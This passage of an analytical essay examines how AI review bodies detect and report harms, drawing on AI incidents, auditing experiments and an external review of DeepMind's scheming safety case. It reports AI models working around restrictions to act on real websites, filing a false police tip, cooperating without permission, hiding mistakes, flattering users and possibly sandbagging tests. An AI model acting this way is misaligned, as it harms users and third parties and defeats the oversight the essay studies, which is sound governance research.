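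The May framework also describes an incident response plan under which employees can raise a possible safety incident for others to assess and escalate. So at about the time the team made its observation, written policy included a channel for reporting it. The record doesn't show whether anyone used the channel, or whether reports made through it went to the SAG.

If nobody had to send the tests to a review body, *i* was zero and the case resembles the explosion at Texas Tech, where no committee had to review the work.

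A review of the test plan might have caught the problem earlier than any alert. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on released products, which makes sense when the aim is to measure everything a model can do. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A reviewer who understood testing methods well could have asked what a very persistent model would do with a task it couldn't solve, and who would monitor its attempts. The reviewer wouldn't have needed to know about the particular software that later failed to ask these questions.

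### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Soon after the attack, OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work by subject, which the Financial Times reported as the end of the team. OpenAI had created the team and the SAG in its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report, the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

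On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin had published without asking OpenAI for comment and later wrote that she should have asked. But the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when she added the denial.

Both accounts could be partly true. A team can keep its name and duties while its members work in different parts of the company, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such a team still exists. Neither side disputes the division by subject, which matters more for review than the name.

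Splitting the work by subject could improve review of harms that fall within one subject. A virologist who sits with the biology researchers will hear about a surprising result sooner than someone in a central office, and will probably understand it better. If most harms are of this kind, the split could raise both i and d.

The disadvantage is that some harms involve more than one subject. The Hugging Face attack involved hacking ability, misaligned behaviour and the security of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI concluded that recognising this kind of behaviour can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves). The reorganisation came after the attack, so it can't have caused it. But the spokesperson named leaders only for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and it isn't obvious which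 of them would be responsible for agents that start cooperating without permission.

If the SAG can recognise a certain danger only when it has one fact from each of three teams, and each team independently passes on its fact 80% of the time, the SAG will get all three facts only 51% of the time. A central team would also have to get the facts from the people who do the work, so it wouldn't automatically do better. It helps if collecting them is the central team's main job and it knows which facts belong together.

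OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, could do the same job under the new arrangement or give it to someone who works for her. The effect of spreading expertise therefore depends largely on whether one person or group has the duty and the time to assemble the whole picture before a case reaches the SAG. Giving someone this job would probably cost less than recreating a separate team, but a separate team might be freer to disagree with the researchers whose models it assesses.

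### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on 25 April.

Users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. In a review published a few days later, OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between following the good test results and following "the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that releasing the update was "the wrong call".

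Many readers thought managers had overruled experts. Willison (2025), commenting on the review, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. On this account, the testers lacked authority, since they spoke up and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

But ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes a fuller passage in which OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had yet become a test that a model had to pass before release. OpenAI's managers therefore knew that something bothered some testers, but had no finding that the model would flatter vulnerable people.

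The managers also seem to have misjudged what their favourable evidence could show. People often enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them should do well in a short test of whether they like it. The A/B results could not resolve the testers' doubts, because sycophancy could have produced both the good results and their sense that the model was odd. Noticing this takes knowledge of testing methods, but not advance knowledge of what was wrong with the model.

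For this reason the release looks mainly like a detection failure and partly like an authority failure. This classification is only moderately certain, because a company that earns money when people use its product also has a commercial reason to trust tests of what users like. The people who chose to release the update may have judged the evidence poorly, or they may have found it easy to accept evidence that favoured a launch.

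OpenAI employees offered other explanations, some of which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed to the unintended effects of a system message, which gives the model standing instructions before a conversation. A better review could have caught the model's sycophancy whatever its cause.

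The SAG probably had no part in the decision, since sycophancy is outside the three areas its framework covers. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, which should help with this fault. It also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, which could help with faults nobody has identified yet. The second promise will work only if the testers don't raise too many false alarms.

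### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India without the board's approval. The search engine used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. It said the board approved the test later.

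OpenAI's independent directors also found out late. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they heard of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. The director was leaving a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

Microsoft bypassed the board, so this was an authority failure. This is the most certain classification of the four, because Microsoft stopped denying the story even though it had good reason to keep denying it. The formula's i was also zero at the time of the test, because nobody sent the board anything to review. But better paperwork would not have helped much if a team could still give an unapproved model to the public. A technical control that kept the model from running outside the company without the board's approval would have been a more direct remedy, and it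 would have worked whether the team had forgotten about the board or deliberately avoided it.

Kokotajlo told Roose he had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If this is true, the members may not have recognised the importance of the reports, or they may have been unwilling to delay a product that both companies badly wanted. They may also have judged, reasonably or not, that a rude chatbot was tolerable. We can't tell from Kokotajlo's second-hand account which explanation is right.

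The employee who told a director about the missed approval in a hallway had the competence to see that it mattered and the courage to report it. But the directors depended on a chance meeting for information that the company's managers could have given them.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police's system marked the tip as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the event "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

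On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other cases in which Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

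This was probably an information failure. Neither training nor job protection would have helped a reviewer assess an action that nobody had noticed. But the police's complaint combines two delays, one in noticing the tip and one in reporting it. If Anthropic's staff took nearly two months to notice the tip, the main problem was inadequate monitoring. If they noticed in July and waited until September to tell the police, most of the delay was a reporting failure. The classification is therefore less certain than for Microsoft's test in India.

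An earlier decision also let models use the live internet during evaluations. The possible harm was fairly easy to foresee, since a model that can fill in forms on websites may fill in the wrong ones. If a review body considered and approved this access, it may have missed the risk. It may also have reasonably accepted the risk, because a test on the real internet shows more about how a model will behave with customers than a test on a copy. Anthropic later suspended the access, which suggests it came to see the risk differently, though bad publicity could also explain the suspension.

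The false tip about an old murder did little harm because a spam filter stopped it. The filter would not have stopped a model from deleting records or sending money, and a two-month delay in repairing that damage could have been serious.

### Which failures become public

These four cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and a former employee told a reporter about the test in India. Failures are much less likely to come to light when they don't anger users, harm another company or involve a former employee who is willing to talk.

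Companies also choose much of what they disclose. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI described six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In them, models had hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to use or uploaded files to the public internet. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that there was no industry-wide framework with clear standards for disclosure. OpenAI also admitted that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing and use, according to SiliconANGLE.

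OpenAI therefore wrote its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee may flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the final decision stays with people who have an interest in the company's reputation.

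A company that discloses six incidents may be safer than one that discloses none, because it looked for incidents and published what it found. Counting published incidents could therefore make the more honest company look less safe.

Three of the four cases rest mainly on companies' own accounts. Companies, like individual reviewers, find it easier to admit to a misjudgement than to suppressing a warning, so these cases may overstate how often reviewers failed to recognise a harm compared with how often they recognised it but kept quiet.

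Successful reviews are even harder to see. If the SAG persuaded OpenAI's leadership to delay a dangerous model by three months, the public might hear only that the model came out in June instead of March. Without knowing how many reviews succeeded, nobody can use public cases to calculate how often reviewers catch problems.

### Interviews about algorithm review boards

Broader studies of review inside organisations can include cases that never became public scandals. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, so they describe an early stage of AI governance, mostly outside the companies that build frontier models.

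Eight of the 17 said their organisation had a board or similar committee that reviewed algorithms. Four of the boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology. Three, including the one in technology, had no power to decide anything. The others decided by majority, by unanimous vote, by consensus or through their chairs.

The boards' expertise also varied. One health board had to include a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and could call in others, such as a health equity specialist. The technology board needed at least one person with a technical background and one who understood the social side of technology. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers. One interviewee said it was hard to get volunteers to contribute on time because the board came second to their main jobs. Lack of time could make capable people miss things,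 as it could on the research ethics boards that inspectors visited in the 1990s.

Hadley and colleagues asked each of the eight boards how it measured its success. Four had no measure or had not yet decided on one. One finance board looked at whether there had been public failures, which has the same weakness as judging an ethics board by its lack of complaints. Only one, a health board, counted the problems it caught before a tool went into use. Even that count can't give a detection rate without an estimate of the problems the board missed, since 12 catches a year could be 12 out of 15 or 12 out of 100.

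The people Hadley and colleagues interviewed considered financial tension the greatest obstacle to responsible AI, and support from leaders and a good fit with existing procedures among the most important conditions for success. This favours the view that independence and authority are the bottleneck, but not strongly, because employees notice when their advice is rejected over a budget or a deadline but can't notice a harm that nobody recognised. The sample was also small and deliberately made up of people likely to take part in responsible AI work.

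The study also mentions large technology companies that announced responsible AI teams with much publicity and later dismantled them. The argument over OpenAI's Preparedness team therefore has precedents, and a review body that depends on such a team for evidence can lose that evidence even if its own rules stay the same.

### Twelve safety frameworks and what their scores measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

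Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies a zero for internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. They also found it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. They point out that other dangerous industries use oversight of this kind to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

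A low score doesn't prove that a company lacks the arrangement. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may not match practice. A company with an active audit department could score zero because its policy doesn't mention the department. Several companies have also rewritten their policies since the study. Still, outsiders have little reason to assume that a company has an internal audit if it doesn't describe one.

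Higher scores were achievable. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, and 75% on risk governance, where the median was 20%. This gap between the median and combined best practice was the widest of the four areas in the study, perhaps because companies can copy an audit department from a bank but can't copy a method for measuring the risk of a new kind of AI model. Improving governance may therefore be fairly cheap, which favours independence when comparing the costs of reforms.

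Two other results bear on whether reviewers can recognise harm. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Such a search could matter because familiar categories such as hacking did not fully describe the agents' unauthorised cooperation at OpenAI. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Two equally skilled reviewers could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether to release it, as the chairs of research ethics boards disagreed about an allergy skin test.

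None of this measures the reviewers' competence. The study's governance headings are decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. These mostly concern who holds which position and who can question whom. Stelling and colleagues also say they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Even if a company earned credit for promising to consult experts, its score would not show whether those experts could find a flaw in a safety case.

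Independence is easier to study than competence because outsiders can learn from a company's policy whether an auditor reports to the board, but not how many dangers the auditor would miss.

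## How dependence changes what reviewers see and report

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. Random selection makes this much better evidence about independence than a comparison of organisations that chose their own rules.

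### Auditors that factories could not choose

Under the new rules, the researchers picked an auditor at random and the factory had to accept it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a full set of measurements usually cost. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

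Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Auditors put 73% of the factories in the narrow range just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

Across all pollutants at these factories, about 44% of the engineers' readings were over the limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors'. If all the violations the auditors reported were real, they were reporting roughly one in three. Under the new rules, they reported about six in seven, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

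Average pollution from the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories released cleaner water. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted.

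The trial included no training. Auditors already had to meet technical standards, and each team needed people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations where the new rules applied. A firm could have sent its better teams to those factories, but differences between certified teams are unlikely to explain such a large change. The auditors evidently had the skill to do honest work but lacked a reason to do it until the rules changed.

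Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the package contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from paying auditors enough to cover the cost of the work, which is more a matter of resources than independence. They argue that the parts depended on each other, since a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that incentive probably had its own effect, although its timing wasn't randomized.

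The lesson transfers only partly to AI companies. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but nobody can check so easily whether a model would help a beginner make a virus, and it is hard to reward reviewers for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. The Gujarat auditors could also recognise harm just by comparing a reading with a legal limit. AI reviewers may not recognise a harm when they see it, in which case even an honest reviewer won't report it.

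The low price of ordinary audits in the trial is more relevant to difficult reviews. It suggests that many auditors never took all the readings, so they failed to look for violations rather than hiding ones they had found. An observer who saw only the missing measurements might have concluded that the auditors were careless or badly trained.

### Bias that reviewers don't notice

A reviewer can favour a client without realising it, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a reading. For *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm five cases with no clear right answer, and used the answers of 130. Half read that they had been hired by the company whose accounting they were judging, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the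 time, compared with 21% for the others.

This difference is modest, and the study found no significant difference on a second measure, how favourably the auditors themselves would have treated the company's accounts. But the tie was only a line of instructions, with no real client or fee. The auditors were probably also on their guard, since the consent form mentioned auditor bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. Their years of experience made no difference to the results, which weakens the case that expertise protects reviewers from bias.

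In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, to play buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a fictional company. The advisers first gave their clients advice on the price. They then privately estimated the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors. Even so, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

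Advisers on a flat fee were biased too. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and advisers who earned more if their client did well, though with only 56 advisers the study could have missed one. In a third experiment everyone received a flat fee, and the private estimates again favoured the client. More than half the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were right.

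If safety reviewers behave the same way, a fixed salary won't be enough to make them impartial. Threatening punishment may not help much either, because people can't easily correct a bias they don't know they have. The threat of re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because auditors knew when they were making up numbers.

However, the advisers in the second and third experiments had already worked on their client's side of a negotiation, which a full-time safety reviewer may never do. The experiments are more relevant to a company leader who promotes a model and then helps judge whether it is safe, as some leaders on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may have to do.

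### A conflict of interest that looks like incompetence

In the four-factor formula, dependence lowers r when reviewers keep quiet about a harm, and it lowers d when they explain away what they see or don't look for the harm.

In the original example, reviewers recognised 30% of the harms for which they had evidence. Suppose they have the skill to recognise 40%, but their ties to the company make them overlook a quarter of those. Anyone who saw that the board had missed 70% of those harms might reasonably send its members on a training course. The table compares a course that raises their skill by ten percentage points with a reform that removes the bias and raises r from 0.8 to 0.9. The other two factors stay at 0.8.

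| Reform | d | r | Harms prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Training | 0.375 | 0.8 | 19 |
| Independence | 0.40 | 0.9 | 23 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.9 | 29 |

Training raises d by less than ten points because the bias still hides a quarter of what the reviewers could now recognise. The two reforms together prevent more additional harm than the sum of their separate effects, so the same spending on training prevents more harm when reviewers are independent.

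These numbers are based on a large assumed bias. If d starts at 0.3 and both reforms cost the same, independence does better only when dependence hides more than about one in eight of the harms that reviewers have the skill to recognise. As a rough comparison, the professional auditors in the experiment rejected 79% of the accounting when they worked for an investor and 71% when they worked for the company. That is about a tenth less, which would leave training slightly ahead. But rejecting debatable accounting isn't the same as recognising a harm, and a salary and colleagues should influence a reviewer more than the experiment's line of instructions.

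Some apparent failures to detect problems may therefore stem from conflicts of interest. Coast's approval of the fictitious surgical gel may be one example, since Coast earned fees by reviewing studies quickly. But hidden bias is a risky explanation because it can account for almost any mistake. Comparing the same reviewers with and without a tie to the company under review, as the Gujarat trial did with audit firms, would provide better evidence. A reviewer who finds most of the problems in another company's file but few in her own employer's probably needs protection more than training.

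### Industry ties on research ethics boards

Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, led a 2006 survey of IRB members at 100 university medical centres. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reports that 36% had at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as research funding, consulting work or shares. About 15% said they had been asked during that year to review a study by a company that had given them money, or by one of its competitors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Review boards conflicts of interest are common*.

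More than 85% of the members said these relationships did not improperly affect decisions. The Moore experiments give a reason not to rely on this, since participants underestimated their own bias. 15% of respondents said that another member had misrepresented a study because of a tie to industry (The Harvard Crimson, 2006). This is closer to evidence of harm, but several respondents could have been describing the same colleague, and they may have been wrong about the motive.

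Rules for disclosing ties were often weak. In Campbell's survey, a third of members said their institution had no formal disclosure process or that they knew of none. A later study from the same hospital's health policy institute found that many institutions lacked clear policies on members' ties and that many boards did not require disclosure, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members’ industry contacts often lacking* (2009).

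MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships* reports that Campbell's team also repeated the original survey. A repeat can show whether ties have become rarer or members disclose them more often, but not whether members with ties make worse decisions. Campbell told Imaging Technology News in 2006 that answering that question would take a different method, such as reviewing past problem cases to see whether a relationship had affected them.

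Even that method would need a comparison with good decisions. If 36% of members have ties and are randomly distributed across boards, a board of ten will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. An investigator would therefore find a member with ties on nearly every board, whether its decision was good or bad. Members with ties may also know more about drug trials, since companies tend to hire consultants who understand their products, and this could hide some of the damage that the ties do.

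Jonathan Green, who runs the office that oversees research on human subjects at NIH, thinks individual ties are a smaller problem than the conflicts of interest built into the review system. In a 2023 paper, he and Rosenfeld argue that every IRB has these conflicts, whether a university or a company runs it. In *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023), Green, speaking for himself and not for NIH, says that researchers, institutions and sponsors all want quick, easy review. The institution controls the board's resources, and an unhappy researcher can complain to its leaders or take her grants elsewhere. Patients would benefit from slower, more careful review, but most don't know the board exists and have no way to hold it to account.

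A board member who owns shares in a sponsor can disclose them and stay out of the decision, but the whole board can't step aside when its university wants the grant. Green and Rosenfeld therefore want government-funded non-profit boards that are independent of research institutions, and a process for hearing claims from patients who think a board's decision harmed them.

If Green and Rosenfeld are right, Campbell's survey counted the less important kind of tie. Comparing members with and without shares could reveal no difference because all of them feel the same pressure from their institution. But Green and Rosenfeld's argument is about incentives and does not establish how many bad approvals those incentives cause. Fox and Argus depended on sponsors' fees and still rejected the fictitious gel. A trial like the one in Gujarat could provide better evidence. It would assign some protocols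 to boards at random, pay the boards centrally and have specialists review a sample again.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SAG and two other oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had communicated them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

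OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

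Each of the three gave a different account of the reasons:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
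- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and he believed OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

All three also denied leaking information to the press about a less easily monitored model.

Both sides say the dispute was about handling information, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues write that staff were developing policies for the investigation as it went on. If the policies were still being developed, Korbak could have broken a rule without realising it, or OpenAI could have decided afterwards that ordinary work was misconduct. A company needs to control sensitive information, not least because outside assessors can't expect much access unless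 they are trusted to keep secrets. Outsiders can't judge whether these dismissals were fair without seeing the rules and the alleged breaches.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague lost his job can't tell which conversations are safe. She may stop talking to outside assessors or decide not to investigate a strange result. Korbak and colleagues were not members of the SAG, so the dismissals would most directly affect i, the chance that evidence reaches reviewers. If staff also stopped looking for problems, less evidence would exist.

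The letter is weak evidence that this has happened, because its authors have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. Counting the concerns staff raise before and after October wouldn't show whether it has, since a fall could mean that there are fewer problems or that staff are more afraid to report them. An anonymous survey by someone outside OpenAI would be more informative.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November. They also asked for clear written rules on working with outside groups, which would help honest staff and make it easier to prove a real breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief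 executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

### What separation can cost

People who put competence first can reply that insiders know the system best. Korbak and colleagues themselves write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". In the Hugging Face case, an internal team saw the agents' message board in May, long before any outsider could have. Barring everyone with ties to a company from its reviews would exclude many of the people most likely to recognise a problem.

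Outside evaluators often have less information than employees do. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and set very short deadlines. An independent reviewer with a week and incomplete information may do worse than an employee who has worked with the model for months.

Suppose that in the original example the company replaces its reviewers with equally skilled outsiders who report everything they recognise, which raises r from 0.8 to 1. If the outsiders receive evidence on only 60% of harms instead of 80%, they prevent about 14 harms in a hundred, compared with the insiders' 15. If independence also raises their d from 0.30 to 0.36, they prevent about 17. So separation can be worth some loss of information, but only if the insiders were fairly biased or unwilling to speak.

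Outside reviewers know less than a developer's own staff partly because the developer chooses what to share. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. A company that withholds information from outsiders can't fairly cite their ignorance as a reason to review itself. But access alone would not give an outsider the experience of having built the model.

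Ties can also be hard to avoid when expertise is scarce. Campbell thought universities and industry could not end their relationships, because scientists need companies' money and companies need places to test their products. He wanted stronger disclosure policies instead. A board that dismissed the 36% of members with ties might lose much of its knowledge of new drugs. It would lose less by keeping them as nonvoting advisers. Their advice could still be biased, so the voting members would need enough knowledge to question it.

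The Gujarat trial increased independence without giving up expertise. The auditors came from the same pool of certified firms as before, but the trial changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. An audit there took about a day in each of three seasons, so a randomly assigned firm could learn what it needed quickly. A frontier model would take longer to understand. A company could allow for this by having an outside body appoint and pay specialists for two or three years at a time, with full access to the company's models and staff. Over that time the specialists might grow close to the people they were reviewing, so the outside body would still need someone else to re-check some of their work.

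## What expert outside reviewers find, and what they need

Several groups of outside reviewers examined AI developers' safety evidence in 2026. Some had little more than published papers, while others worked in the company's office. Every group included people with relevant skills, so comparing their work helps show how much a review depends on time, access and independence from the company.

### Six reviewers and a published safety case

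In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers tested that argument.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. It then cites its own tests, which indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

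The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, although some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

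The reviewers first studied a method for reviewing safety cases. Each then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument, and then criticised each other's work. The team also worked out how a model inside Google might cause harm, read the sources DeepMind cited, and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify using the system.

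The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind meant by severe harm. The case gave examples, such as cyberattacks, but no threshold, and a related DeepMind paper left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant some teams at Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The same test results would be much less reassuring if it meant the whole company. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything about Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research.

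The most serious problem was with a premise behind the first step, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees.

The reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Each accident required only access to an important system and controls that failed, not stealth. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's outage may have cost $2 billion in the UK alone. A saboteur could presumably make the same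 kind of change on purpose and call it a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues thought the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show stealth at the level of top humans on DeepMind's tasks. They thought the results only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

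### Which findings needed skill, distance or time

A reviewer needed hardly any knowledge of AI to notice that "severe harm" had no definition. Engineers in medicine or car manufacturing routinely specify the harm they want to prevent, and a checklist could include an item for this. Outsiders may have more easily noticed that the scope of internal deployment was vague, because an employee who knows which teams use the model may not notice that the document doesn't name them. But a Google employee from another department would have had the same advantage, so a reviewer doesn't need to be independent of the company to have it.

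Time mattered more for finding the faulty premise, because a patient reader without much technical background could have checked whether DeepMind's evidence matched its label. Thinking of CrowdStrike required some knowledge of how large computer systems fail, which a specialist in language models might not have.

Judging the test results took specialist skill. A reviewer has to know that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and that failure on an artificial task may be weak evidence of its ability in a real workplace.

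The team's records contain some rare direct evidence about *d*, reviewers' chance of recognising a problem. Members' notes from their first reading already included many of the main concerns, and the number a member could identify at that stage was "clearly correlated" with experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance. The sample is only six people, and Barrett and colleagues give no figures. Still, the experienced members evidently recognised problems sooner than the others did.

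Better access would have saved the reviewers some time. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four person-months building substitutes for information missing from the case. They write that with close contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for that information.

Nothing in the review shows that an insider would have been afraid to report these problems. Independence may have mattered more for publication, since a company has little reason to publish a long list of faults in its own argument. It may also have made the review too harsh. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, and they held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. People who set out to find faults will find some in almost any document, and the team had no sound safety case for comparison.

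The reviewers marked DeepMind down for departing from a format for safety cases, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the method they were applying. This is a reason to give less weight to their complaints about format, but the missing definitions are still a problem.

The team also did not pursue some of its own doubts. When the members reread their first notes, they found several significant points they had never developed, including that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

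### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

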